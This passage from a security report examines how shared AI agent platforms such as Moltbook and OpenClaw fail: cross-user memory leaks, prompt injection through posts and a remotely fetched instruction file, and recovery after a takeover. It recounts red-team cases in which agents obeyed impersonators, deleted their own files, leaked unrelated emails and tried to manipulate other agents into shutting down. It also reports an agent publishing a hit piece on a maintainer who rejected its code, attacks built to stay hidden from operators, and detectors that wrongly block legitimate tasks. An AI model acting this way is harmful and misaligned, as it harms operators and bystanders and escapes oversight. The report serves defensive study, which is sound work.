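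Cleaning worked well on Slack, where the memory held only conversation. For the hospital records, the memory also held program code from earlier answers. Cleaning removed the sentence about "last year" but left the code that counted back 12 months, and the agent copied that code. Without cleaning, 98 per cent of the failures on eICU were confident wrong answers, which a user would be unlikely to notice.

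These rates don't measure how often contamination happens in an ordinary office, because the researchers chose habits that would cause errors and paired them with related tasks. GPT-4o is also an old model. But newer work suggests labels alone won't solve the problem. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), the prompt stated whose preferences were whose and gave priority to the current user's, yet models sometimes applied another user's, such as a colleague's preference for hot drinks or business-class flights.

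### Non-interference

The strictest standard for separating users is non-interference: nothing one user does changes anything another user sees. Let h be the full history of what everyone does on the platform, and let h − A be the same history with all of Ann's actions removed. If V(h) is everything Ben sees, Ann doesn't interfere with Ben when

V(h) = V(h − A) for every possible history h.

Because language models choose words partly at random, "equal" here means that Ben has the same chance of seeing each result in both cases. The hospital example fails this test because Ben gets a different patient count depending on whether Ann spoke to the agent first. An access filter is a weaker protection, since it can stop Ben from reading Ann's files but still let her actions change his answers.

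In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) claim that SEAGENT, their system for controlling what agents may do, provides non-interference, meaning that one user's actions cannot affect another's session. SEAGENT tracks how information flows between agents and tools, and blocks flows that match its rules. It keeps each user's conversation, tool calls, replies, flow record and memory separate. They argue that a user's tool calls and replies depend only on that user's own conversation and memory, and that the flow record depends only on that user's calls and memory. If so, another user cannot affect the calls, replies or flow record.

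This follows for the parts on that list, but a working platform has others. Non-interference across the whole platform needs further assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The platform always identifies the user correctly | An attacker changes the user named in a stored run, as at LangSmith |
| Ann's actions don't change what Ben's tools return | Ann moves a meeting in a calendar they share |
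| Ann can't change the documents Ben's agent searches | Ann adds a false document to a shared collection |
| Ann can't change the rules for Ben's agent | Ann selects "always allow", and SEAGENT adds a permanent exception to a shared set of rules |

The last failure could occur in SEAGENT itself, because the paper doesn't list the rules among the parts SEAGENT keeps separate for each user. Giving each user a separate set of rules would fix it.

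Ji and colleagues didn't test separation between users, because they considered the design sufficient. Their experiments covered other attacks, and on AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection tests, SEAGENT reduced the attack success rate from 39 per cent to zero. That is good evidence for its rules on information flow, but the experiments didn't show whether Ann can affect Ben.

Full non-interference would also block influence that people want. In the paper's smart-home example, a guest leaves a message and the owner asks the agent to read it, so the guest's input has to affect what the owner sees. A platform can therefore aim for non-interference between unrelated customers, but it needs rules about which influence to allow between colleagues.

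### Detecting bad requests instead

Some developers would rather detect bad requests than redesign their tools and databases. Detection can work with systems they can't change, and it can catch misuse that separation allows. If Carla's agent exports ten years of Dune's guest records, every access check will pass, but a monitor can flag the request as unusual. Baig and colleagues accept that detection is useful because it makes a successful hijacking less likely, while separation limits the damage.

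A defence that usually works can still let many attacks through. A detector that misses 1 per cent of attacks, for example, lets through about 100 of every 10,000. When the researchers kept the hotel argument but told the agent never to fetch another hotel's data, it leaked nothing in 33 trials, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent. As a rule of thumb, it takes about 30,000 trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a defence fails less than once in 10,000 attempts. Even then, an attacker may try something the trials didn't include.

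The rate can also change when the provider switches models. In the hotel test, with the argument available and no warning in the prompt, Claude Opus 5 obeyed none of 26 blatant injections and the GPT-5.6 models none of 30. GPT-5.4 mini obeyed 18 of 36, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 27 of 36. Monitoring from outside the model also missed cases. The researchers' first detector for agents that forged their hotel file caught only five of the 12, because it looked for a new file and the other seven agents had edited the existing one.

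Detectors also stop legitimate work. Ji and colleagues tested IsolateGPT, which has a language model plan each task and flags steps outside the plan. It wrongly flagged 18 per cent of legitimate tasks that needed two tools. It let through fewer than 1 per cent of the AgentDojo attacks, but when planted text in a document store reached the planning model, between 43 and 55 per cent of attacks succeeded. Ji and colleagues built a competing defence, SEAGENT, so they had an interest in finding these faults, but the weakness to planted text is plausible for any defence whose detector reads the attacker's text.

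A detector can't classify some requests by their wording. A comparison of Dune and Reef is routine if Carla wants it, but it is a leak if a guest's note prompted it. The detector could look at where the request came from, but deciding whether to allow it requires a record of what Carla authorised for that session.

### What separation costs a team

Giving each customer its own copy of every model is expensive. A provider with 50 customers and four models would need 200 model servers instead of four. Arceo and Narsing avoid this by sharing the models and separating only their input text. This is reasonable if the models keep no data between requests, though some customers may still want their own hardware.

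An agent that sees only the current user's notes can't learn from that user's coworkers. A filter tested by So and colleagues, which kept only the current user's notes, ended the misuse of logins but left the agent with no notes for 44 to 48 of 60 tasks. That did little harm in their test because the agent could always look up the user's own password. A support team would lose more if each member's agent had to rediscover how to fix the same printer.

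A team can keep each person's memory private by default and use a separate team memory for only what someone chooses to share. *Always-On Agents* (2026) proposes that saving information to shared memory may keep or narrow the group that can see it, but must never silently widen it. If Ann's agent learns something in a project with three members, it can save the fact for those three but not for the whole company. Passwords and tokens should stay out of the team memory.

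Yang and colleagues suggest recording the user, task and scope behind each memory entry, and checking that the entry still applies before using it for someone else. They also suggest that agents write new code from a cleaned description instead of copying old code, though shared memory would then save less time. With a team memory, staff could agree that "last year" means the calendar year and save that definition for everyone. The agent would then give them all the same count, and anyone who disagreed could see where the definition came from.

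## Taking over an agent through what it reads on the platform

A forum for agents can't use filters to keep one customer's text away from another's agent, because it exists so that agents will read what strangers write. On Moltbook, an attacker needs only a free account to put text in front of thousands of agents. If an agent obeys instructions in that text, the attacker can direct it and use whatever access its operator has given it.

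### What an agent reads when it wakes

OpenClaw, the program behind most Moltbook agents, has a timer called a heartbeat. By default, it starts the model every 30 minutes with an instruction to work through a checklist in the agent's workspace (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, *Agents of Chaos*, 2026). If nothing on the list needs attention, the model returns a fixed reply that OpenClaw hides from the operator.

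An agent's visits to Moltbook start from an entry on that list. The software developer Simon Willison quoted the original entry, which had the agent fetch a file from Moltbook's website every four hours or more "and follow it". The interval drops to 30 minutes in a later copy of the entry, found in *AyliFox Agent* on ClawHub, a registry of skills for OpenClaw. According to Shemesh, the file directs the agent to check for new instructions, read direct messages, browse the feed and decide whether to post.

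On each visit, three kinds of text could steer the agent.

| Text | Who can write it | Why the agent might obey | Which agents it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's post | Anyone with an account | The model follows part of the post as an instruction | Those that happen to read it |
| A direct message claiming to come from the operator | Anyone whose messages the agent accepts | The model accepts the claim | The one that receives it |
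| The platform's instruction file | Whoever controls the file | The operator's own checklist says to follow it | Every agent with that checklist |

Moltbook's messaging rules require a sender to request a conversation first. Accepting the request shows that the agent is willing to talk, but it doesn't prove who the sender is.

Agents are already instructed to follow the instruction file, so an attacker who controls it doesn't need to trick anyone. On the 30-minute schedule, every working agent would fetch a replaced file within half an hour, and the average agent within 15 minutes. On the original schedule, fetching it could take up to about four hours. Moltbook could then restore the file, but that wouldn't undo anything the agents had already done or saved to memory.

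Willison warned of this in January, noting that the site's owner could turn malicious or an intruder could break in. ClawHub flagged the Moltbook skill for the same reason, though it said the skill was plausibly a normal social network client.

The open database let intruders rewrite posts, but probably not this file, which Moltbook publishes separately as plain text. Some agents don't get the file from Moltbook. OpenSkillIndex's *Awesome-omni-skill moltbook* is a modified copy of the skill, and it fetches the file from another party's GitHub account. Anyone who installs that copy is trusting whoever controls the account, however well Moltbook protects its own website.

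### Reading the same post 48 times a day

Suppose a hostile post stays at the top of the feed, and Ann's agent reads it every time it wakes, 48 times a day. If the agent has an independent 1 per cent chance of obeying at each reading, the chance that it obeys at least once that day is 1 − 0.99^48, or about 38 per cent. On the four-hour schedule, with six readings a day, it would be about 6 per cent.

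The readings may well not be independent. The same model, reading the same words under the same instructions, will tend to react the same way each time. A 1 per cent average can also hide large differences between agents, as this table shows for 1,000 agents that each read the post 48 times:

| How the 1 per cent average arises | Agents hijacked in a day |
|---|---|
| Every agent has a 1 per cent chance at each reading | About 383 |
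| One agent in ten has a 10 per cent chance, and the rest never obey | About 99 |
| One agent in 100 always obeys, and the rest never do | 10 |

A test that showed the post to each agent once would give about 1 per cent in all three cases.

According to VentureBeat, in February 2026 a single attack on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time when the model was operating a graphical interface without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6 per cent. If the attempts had been independent, it would have passed that level by the eighth.

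Repetition can also help the attacker more than the simple calculation suggests. An attacker who sees a post fail can rewrite it, so later readings may be more dangerous than the first. An agent may save part of the post in its notes and later read it as its own reminder.

An agent that obeys instructions planted in a post may repost them for other agents to read. If each copy reaches m new agents, and each agent has a chance p of obeying and reposting it, one hijacked agent leads to m × p more on average. The attack grows while that number is above one. If p is 1 per cent, each copy has to reach more than 100 new agents for the attack to grow.

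### Orders from people who don't operate the agent

Shapira and colleagues tested what happens when other people give orders to someone's agent. In early 2026, they ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to interact with the agents and try to break them. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, lasting memory, unrestricted command-line access and access to Discord, a chat service. Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights.

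The agents often complied with plain requests. Doug and Mira listed, created and moved files for a researcher who wasn't their operator. Another researcher told Ash that time was running out and received a list of 124 emails, then the text of nine that were unrelated to the researcher. Jarvis refused to give a researcher a Social Security number from its operator's email. When asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it without removing the number, bank account or medical details.

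#### Impersonating the operator

A researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's operator. In the channel where the two had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID didn't match and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. This time Ash accepted the false identity, deleted its own memory and configuration files, took a new name and reassigned administrative access.

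Discord supplied the same permanent ID in both channels. The defence failed because checking the ID was left to the model, which did it only once. After the two weeks ended, a researcher used the same trick to make Ash email a fabricated accusation to its full mailing list.

#### A rule book that someone else could edit

One attack closely resembles the danger posed by Moltbook's instruction file. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to keep a link to it in memory. The document was on a GitHub page that the researcher could edit at any time, and the researcher later added "holidays", each with its own rules of behaviour.

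When the researcher reminded Ash to check which day it was, Ash followed the new rules and tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. Ash then shared the link with another agent without being asked, which gave the researcher a possible way to influence that agent too.

#### Using up the operator's resources

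Some of the harm required no secrets or special authority. A researcher told Ash and Flux to reply to each other's messages, and they continued for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens (the units in which model companies charge for text). Ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each overwhelmed an agent's mail server. In another case, a researcher blamed Ash for a real privacy violation, rejected each remedy it offered and got it to agree to leave its own server, so the operator had to tell it to stay.

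#### What the agents refused

The agents resisted many of the more obvious attacks. One decoded a hidden message meant to spread among Moltbook agents, recognised it as an attempt to steal data and refused to post it. It also rejected instructions in an image and more than 14 variations on fake system commands. Other agents refused to forge an email's sender or alter stored emails.

Doug and Mira also rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their real operator and said an impostor had taken over his Discord account. But they checked the claim by asking that same Discord account, and an impostor would have given the same answer as the real operator. In a separate case, Doug warned Mira that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests to both of them, and Mira became more cautious.

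The agents were better at recognising text that looked like an attack than at judging who was entitled to make an ordinary request. This is worrying because an attacker can make a request that looks ordinary.

The researchers were looking for individual failures, so the study doesn't show how often such attacks work. Several people tried to impersonate an operator before one succeeded. The setup also made obedience more likely. On the study's website, Shapira says the agents had a mandate to help any researcher who asked, so listing files for one was arguably part of their job. That doesn't excuse disclosing unrelated people's emails or deleting the operator's files.

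The heartbeat often failed during the study, and people prompted most of the agents' actions, so the results show more about how agents treat strangers than about what they do when they wake without a prompt.

### How many Moltbook posts contain injected instructions

*The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest count of posts containing patterns associated with prompt injection. The researchers collected 2,615,098 posts from 27 January to 14 April 2026 and searched their titles and text for 11 such patterns, including phrases addressed to AI agents reading the post, orders to ignore earlier instructions, fake system markers and fragments of web commands. The search flagged 9,247 posts (0.35 per cent) from 1,746 agents.

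At that rate, an agent that read 200 random posts would have about an even chance of seeing a flagged one. Real agents don't read at random, and popular posts may contain more or fewer injections than the rest.

The true number could be higher or lower. The patterns could match a harmless tip about using Moltbook, because agents post there by sending web commands, and they would miss an injection written in ordinary polite language. Gautam and colleagues haven't measured how often either error occurs. Their collection also missed more than 90 per cent of the posts on 9 February, the busiest day.

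*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) reports a much higher figure, 18.4 per cent, but this measures how common instructions are on the site, not how common attacks are. The researchers scored 39,026 posts by 14,490 agents for commands and other language that might prompt a reader to act, and 7,173 posts scored above zero. Honest advice to back up a file could qualify. The figure helps explain why filtering is difficult, since an agent that ignored every post containing an instruction would miss nearly a fifth of all posts.

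Manik and Wang also found that risky posts drew more replies enforcing the community's norms than neutral posts did. Those replies can protect an agent only if it reads them before acting. Injection was one of many problems on the site. *When Agents Talk* (2026) identified 74 classes of malicious activity there and profiled two spam campaigns.

These counts show what people and agents posted, but not whether any agent obeyed. For that, the best evidence comes from controlled tests.

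### How often current models obey

Anthropic's mid-2026 results are the most encouraging. It tested its models on a benchmark developed with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. According to TechFeed, the benchmark uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tools and graphical interfaces. Single attempts succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 0.5 per cent of the time against its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

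The Decoder reports that the attack success rates after 15 attempts were 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 and 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. Two other Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, had rates of 2.6 and 2.8 per cent. In a separate test of browser agents, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. Anthropic describes a later model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust yet on the Gray Swan benchmark.

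If each reading carried an independent 0.2 per cent chance of Ann's agent obeying, the chance of it obeying at least once in a day of 48 readings would be about 9 per cent. The real figure would probably be lower, because the benchmark's success rate after 15 tries was 2.0 per cent, and independent tries would have given about 3 per cent. To keep spreading, a self-spreading post would need to reach more than 500 new agents per copy, five times as many as in the earlier example.

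These numbers apply to agents running one of the strongest models, but OpenClaw lets each operator choose the model. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, found that 19.6 per cent of attack runs succeeded on average when judged by another model, and 15.4 per cent under a stricter rule-based check. The average includes old models such as Claude 3 Haiku, so it doesn't represent the rate for today's best models.

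A newer or larger model isn't always safer. Attackers succeeded in 26.3 per cent of runs with GPT-5 and 12.6 per cent with GPT-5.4, but only 8.4 per cent with the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. The small model may sometimes have been too weak to carry out the attacker's task. If so, its operator would still be vulnerable to attackers who tried simpler tasks.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 found few failures when the attack came directly through the chat, but more when it came through tools and outside content. A forum post reaches an agent as outside content.

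How often an attack succeeds also depends on the attacker's aim. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) describes 3,000 trials in which models prepared industrial documents, such as customs classifications, from files containing injected instructions. Attackers succeeded in 65.1 per cent of trials overall. Depending on the task, they got false information into the result in 74 to 97 per cent of trials, but extracted data in only 61 to 71 per cent. Getting agents to repeat a false rumour may therefore be easier than getting them to hand over their files.

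An operator may not notice either kind of success. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) tested four models against attacks in which the agent carries out the injected instruction, returns to the user's task and leaves no trace in its final answer. The researchers could deliberately produce these hidden successes with text in a single tool result. A scheduled visit to a forum may leave the operator no final answer to inspect, because OpenClaw hides the reply when the agent has nothing to report.

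### What would keep an agent from obeying strangers

Shapira and colleagues consider prompt injection a structural feature of language models rather than a fixable bug. The results for Opus 5 show that a company can still make it rare for a model to obey injected instructions. Rare failures still matter, though, because an attacker on a forum can try thousands of agents with almost no effort.

Google protects its Gemini assistant with several defences, including programs that look for injected text, reminders to the model, removal of suspicious links and requests for the user's confirmation. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes the threat as one that a company can't solve permanently. On a shared forum, the platform and the operator can add four protections.

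#### Marking who wrote each piece of text

The agent's software can label every post with the name of the account that wrote it and a note that the text comes from a stranger. As in a shared memory, the name is useful only if it comes from a verified login, so the software should also remove any imitation labels from the post's text.

The model still has to read the post, and it may obey a stranger even when the post is correctly labelled. Labels can also disappear when the agent summarises what it has read. If "a stranger wants agents to check this page daily" becomes "check this page daily" in the agent's notes, the agent has no reason to distrust the instruction on its next run. This is another reason to record the source of each memory entry.

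#### Accepting commands only from the operator

Ordinary software can check the sender's permanent account ID before a message reaches the model as a command. This would have stopped the false "Chris" in both channels without relying on Ash to remember to check. The rule can be simpler on Moltbook, because Ann already has a private way to instruct her agent. Its software can treat all forum messages as coming from strangers, including any that appear to come from her.

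This doesn't help when Ann herself asks for a summary of the day's posts and one of them is hostile, because the agent reads it on her genuine command. It also fails if someone steals her account. If she loses access to the account, a strict agent will refuse her too, so she needs to set up a separate recovery method beforehand. An agent that serves the public has to accept some requests from strangers, and its operator should list those requests in the software instead of leaving the model to judge each one.

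#### Signing the instruction file

Moltbook could sign its instruction file with a private key kept off the web server. The agent's software would check the signature before showing the file to the model, and reject any version older than the last one it had accepted. If an intruder broke into the website and replaced the file, agents would then ignore the replacement.

A signature proves only that someone with the key approved the file. It does not protect against a malicious owner or an employee who signs a harmful change. It also does not show whether a new owner, such as Meta after it bought Moltbook, will use the file as the old one did. Operators could require their own approval for each new version, though many would probably approve changes without reading them. The copied skill that fetches its routine from GitHub would also need to check a signature, and its users would have to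 decide whose signature to trust.

A better solution is for agents to stop fetching instructions written in ordinary language. A short program can check messages, read the feed and give the model a chance to post, since this routine is fixed. The platform would then need to supply only data, such as the number of posts it allows per hour. New features would have to wait for a software update, but that seems acceptable in exchange for removing a way to command every agent at once.

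#### Fewer permissions while reading

The operator can divide the work between two runs of the agent. The first reads Moltbook and can reply there, but has no access to mail, private files, the command line or the agent's main memory. The second has those permissions but never reads text from strangers. If a post hijacks the first run, the attacker gets little more than the use of a forum account. Limits on what the agent can spend or send can reduce the damage if the separation fails.

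A hijacked reader can still spread the attack by reposting it, so the platform also needs to limit how quickly accounts can post. The larger difficulty is passing useful information from the first run to the second. Fixed fields are enough for a refund request, but a forum post's value is mostly in its free text. If the reader writes a summary for the second run, the summary may contain the hostile instruction.

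Ann could read each summary and decide what to pass on, but this would make the agent less convenient. Willison found plenty of useful technical information among the science fiction on Moltbook, and an agent that could apply such a tip immediately would save Ann time. But it would have to be free to act on a stranger's words, and an attacker could exploit that same freedom.

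## After a takeover: shutting the intruder out and establishing who acted

Once someone has hijacked an agent, the provider has to shut the intruder out and identify which of the agent's actions were the intruder's. These jobs can conflict, because deleting the agent and starting again is the quickest way to clean it but also destroys most of the evidence.

### The order of recovery

On a platform that runs its customers' agents, recovery takes six steps.

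| Step | What the provider does | What can happen until then |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop scheduled runs | Turns off timers, ends running sessions, and saves a copy of each agent's memory, instructions and logs | A steered agent keeps acting |
| 2. Revoke agent keys | Makes every exposed key useless | The intruder keeps posting and sending messages as the agent |
| 3. Revoke outside-service credentials | Cancels the agent's tokens at Gmail, Slack and so on | A copied token works from the intruder's own computer, even with the agent stopped |
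| 4. Inspect memory and instructions | Removes planted text or restores an older copy | The agent would obey the intruder again as soon as it restarted |
| 5. Return each agent to its operator | Confirms who the operator is, then issues new keys | The operator is locked out |
| 6. Notify those affected | Tells operators, and people who dealt with the agent, what happened | People go on believing false messages |

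The order matters mainly because cancelling a credential and replacing it are separate acts. The provider should cancel at once but issue replacements only at step 5. Suppose Ann's agent runs every half hour and has a planted instruction in its memory to forward her mail to a stranger. If the provider gives the agent new credentials at nine and inspects its memory just after noon, the agent will run about six times with both the planted instruction and working access to her mail.

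Some of the order is flexible. Steps 2 and 3 can happen together, and a stolen Gmail token is usually more urgent than a forum key. The provider should also send operators an initial warning on the first day, because it cannot revoke some keys itself, as was the case at Drift. The warning should not go through the agent, since a hijacked agent may not pass it on.

### Why new keys don't clean an agent

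Replacing an agent's keys stops someone who copied the old ones, but text planted in the agent's memory stays there, as it did in the attack on AgentCore. The agent follows that text on its next run, using its new key.

The planted text may also be hard to recognise. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* quotes Sailesh Mishra and Sean P. Morgan of Palo Alto Networks, who warn that an attacker can plant fragments that look harmless separately but that the agent later assembles into an instruction. For example, an attacker might plant a note that a certain web page lists the team's payment rules and, a week later, a reminder to check the payment rules before sending an invoice. Someone reading the notes one at a time would probably approve both.

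Restoring the memory from a copy made before the intrusion is therefore safer than picking out bad entries, but the agent loses whatever it has learned since that copy, and the provider has to know when the intrusion began. Moltbook had been open for four days before it stopped strangers from rewriting posts. An operator who assumed the intrusion began on the first day would have had to discard only four days of notes. The loss would be much greater if an intruder had gone undetected for six months.

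Moltbook couldn't do this for its members, because their agents' memories were on their own computers. It could close the site and cancel agent keys, but the operators had to do most of steps 1, 3 and 4 themselves. It could have helped them by listing the posts that intruders had altered, if it had an unaltered copy to compare with.

### Proving ownership after every secret has leaked

Step 5 was the difficult step for Moltbook. According to BeyondMachines' *Researcher Reports that AI Social Network Moltbook Leaks All AI Agent Authentication*, owners had no web login and no way to recover a password, so the agent key was the only means of access. Cancelling every key would have locked out every legitimate agent along with any intruder.

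Jamieson O'Reilly, who had found the open database independently of Wiz, proposed two ways around this. The first was to let agents exchange an old key for a new one during a limited period. This would keep the site running, but a thief with the old keys could make the same exchange. On the original four-hour schedule, the average agent would have reached the exchange about two hours after it opened, while a thief's script could have started within the first second.

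O'Reilly's second proposal was to email new keys to the owners. This works only if the site has their correct addresses. The addresses were in the same open database, so an intruder might have replaced an owner's address with their own. If the count of about 6,000 owners' addresses is right, the site could have emailed only about a third of the 17,000 owners.

The claim token and verification code had leaked with the key, so neither could prove who owned an agent. The best remaining proof was the X post with which the owner had claimed the agent. An intruder could copy the verification code from the database but couldn't sign in to the owner's X account or backdate a post there. Moltbook could have looked for the earliest X post containing the code, then asked the account's holder to post a new random code. It would have needed to find the original post because an intruder might have altered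 the owner's X name in the database.

This method fails if the owner has deleted the post or lost the X account. It also fails for agents that nobody had claimed before the leak, since anyone holding the leaked claim token could have claimed them first. Moltbook could only close those accounts and let people register again, which would have done little harm because most accounts had never posted.

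### What Moltbook did, and what is still unknown

VKTR reports that Moltbook went offline temporarily and reset every agent key. NHIMG, a company that trains organisations to manage credentials for software, reviewed the coverage and found no source confirming that all the keys had changed. Wiz's log of the fixes doesn't list a reset. The reset probably happened, but neither VKTR nor Wiz explains how owners received their new keys.

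Moltbook later added an owner login, which it had previously lacked. ClawHub's *Lumos Skill*, a reposted copy of Moltbook's instruction file, describes a dashboard where owners can replace a lost or stolen key. To get access, an owner verifies an email address and then posts from an X account. If an agent was claimed before the email check existed, it uses its key to submit its owner's email address. The owner then follows an emailed link and proves control of the X account. The X check is essential for these agents because someone with a stolen key could submit their own email address.

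Moltbook seems to have made the new login compulsory for at least some agents. In a log on ChatBotKit, an agent reports that Moltbook wouldn't accept any request that needed a login until the agent's owner verified both accounts. The agent couldn't proceed because it didn't know its owner's email address. This is one agent's account of its error messages, so it is weak evidence of a general policy. Such a policy would be good, though, because a key that may have leaked shouldn't work until its owner has vouched for it.

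It is also unclear how much abuse took place before the fix. NHIMG found no confirmation that anyone except the researchers had copied the database in bulk. It does cite a March 2026 TechCrunch report that people had used exposed credentials to pose as agents, and that some of the alarming viral posts came about this way. The report quotes Ian Ahl of the security company Permiso, who said "you could grab any token you wanted", but this describes what was possible rather than a particular case. Some impersonation seems likely, but there is no public list of the accounts or posts involved.

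### What a valid key is worth as evidence

Suppose a post promoting a cryptocurrency scam appears under the name of Ann's agent, and Ann blames an intruder. The site's records show that the request carried the agent's valid key. An investigator can measure the value of this evidence by comparing how likely it is under each explanation:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if Ann's agent made the post ÷ chance of the evidence if an intruder did)

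If three in four disputed posts on the site come from the operator's own agent, the odds that Ann's agent made this one start at 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. The request certainly carried the key if her agent made the post, and very probably did if an intruder made it while anyone could copy the keys. The second probability is assumed to be 95 per cent, because intruders could also rewrite posts without a key.

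Now suppose Ann's agent also signs each post with a private key that has never left her computer, as it would sign requests made with a holder-bound token. The site has only the public key, so even an intruder with a copy of the entire database would have to break into Ann's machine to forge a signature. We assume a 1 per cent chance that an intruder manages this, and a 99 per cent chance that Ann's agent signs correctly.

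| Evidence | Chance if Ann's agent posted | Chance if an intruder posted | Odds afterwards | Probability that it was Ann's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid agent key | 100% | 95% | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| Valid signature | 99% | 1% | 297 to 1 | 99.7% |
| No valid signature | 1% | 99% | 1 to 33 | 3% |

The valid agent key changes the investigator's estimate by only one percentage point, so the conclusion is just the investigator's initial opinion of Ann. The signature nearly settles the question either way. The percentages are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend on their exact values, because the database leak gave intruders the agent key but not the private key.

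To be reliable, the signature has to cover the text of the post, so that rewriting the post in the database invalidates the signature. Ann also has to publish her public key somewhere besides the site, such as her X profile, because an intruder who can write to the database could replace the copy on the site.

Even then, a missing signature clears Ann only if she had no reason to leave it off. If half of guilty operators posted unsigned so that they could claim a hijacking later, the probability that Ann's side made the unsigned post would be about 60 per cent instead of 3. A site can prevent this by refusing unsigned posts, though a guilty operator could still claim that someone had stolen the private key.

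A signature also can't show whether Ann or a stranger's planted text steered her agent, because the agent signs in both cases. If the platform runs the agent, the agent's private key is on the provider's machine. Ann can keep a key on her phone and sign her own commands and approvals with it, but she can't use it to sign what the agent does while she sleeps.

### Blaming the innocent and excusing the guilty

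Weak evidence can lead a moderator to punish an operator for an intruder's post, or to believe an operator who falsely claims a hijacking. In an example with the same percentages as before, the operators' own agents made 750 of 1,000 disputed posts and intruders made the other 250.

| Moderator's rule | Innocent operators blamed | Guilty operators excused |
|---|---|---|
| A valid key means the operator is responsible | About 238 of 250 | None |
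| Believe every claim of hijacking | None | 750 of 750 |
| A valid signature means the operator is responsible | 2 or 3 of 250 | 7 or 8 of 750 |

The last row assumes that nobody leaves off a signature on purpose. With the key alone, a stricter moderator can only exchange one error for the other. Which is worse depends on the consequences. Hiding a post on weak evidence does little harm, while naming Ann publicly as a fraudster could do a great deal. (Courts deal with this through the burden of proof.)

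A publicised leak makes the second error more tempting. After 31 January, any Moltbook owner who regretted a post could plausibly blame an intruder. Even owners whose keys had never left their computers could do so, because Wiz had shown that strangers could edit posts without a key.

### The "MJ Rathbun" case

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a free plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires a human who understands the code to take part. The agent then published a post attacking his character. Shambaugh described the episode on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) and three follow-up posts.

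The dispute was over whether a person had ordered the attack, not which account had made it, so a signature would have added nothing.

The best evidence came from the agent's public activity on GitHub, the site where it submitted code. Shambaugh and a reader found that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. According to The Shamblog, the attack appeared eight hours into that stretch. Few people could type for 59 hours, so the pattern is strong evidence that software was at work. But it does little to show whether someone ordered the attack, because one short message would have been enough and the rest of the pattern would look the same.

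About a week after the attack, someone came forward anonymously as the operator. They called the project a social experiment and said the agent ran on OpenClaw in an isolated virtual machine, switching between models from several companies. They denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand, and said they sent the agent only brief replies, such as telling it to respond however it wanted. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator apologized conditionally to Shambaugh. The operator didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

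Shambaugh had asked anyone claiming to operate the agent to send him a unique code and then post it from one of the agent's accounts. That test proves that someone controls the account when they post the code, but not who they are or what they typed a week earlier. The operator did publish the statement on the agent's own blog, which is similar evidence of control.

In his fourth post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that an operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an AI. He based this partly on the operator's statement, which contained spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts used straight ones. This suggests two different writers. He also noted that the whole statement might be invented and that the only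 activity logs were GitHub's.

The operator also published the file that set the agent's personality. It had one line instructing the agent not to back down and another instructing it to champion free speech, but no order to attack anyone. OpenClaw lets an agent edit this file itself, and the operator didn't know when those two lines had appeared. If the operator wrote them, the attack was a fairly predictable result of careless instructions. If the agent added them, the operator's main failing was not checking the file. A dated history of the file would have shown when the lines appeared and might have shown who added them.

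By then it was probably too late to recover one. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* reports that the operator deleted the virtual machine and server, leaving the agent's internal structure "unrecoverable". The deletion removed the evidence that could have confirmed or disproved the operator's account, though it may have been a sincere attempt to end the harm.

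Shambaugh's three explanations don't include an outsider hijacking the agent, and nothing published suggests that one did. But the operator said the agent had spent time on Moltbook, where strangers could have planted text for it to read. Any record of what it read there would have been on the deleted machine.

The operator was still anonymous when Weiss interviewed Shambaugh on 9 March for *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*. Shambaugh thought the operator's account was more likely true than not. He thought the only way to find the person was to subpoena GitHub for an email address, then subpoena Google for the identity of whoever was behind it. Moltbook's records might not have helped, because joining the site took only an unverified X account, as Shambaugh says in Slashdot's *Autonomous AI Agent Apparently Tries to Blackmail Maintainer Who Rejected Its Code*.

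Shambaugh argues that it matters little who was behind the attack, since one person with a hundred such agents could harass thousands of people whether or not the agents needed orders. That is largely true for future victims, but the question still matters for judging this operator, because ordering an attack is worse than failing to supervise a program. The surviving evidence can't show which happened.

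### What a platform should record

A platform that runs agents can keep the records that were missing here. In the earlier example, a stranger's calendar invitation gets Ann's agent to post her appointments in a public Slack channel. A useful log entry for that incident would contain five things.

| Record | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Ann, under a permission she gave on 3 March | Whose authority the agent used, and how the platform knew |
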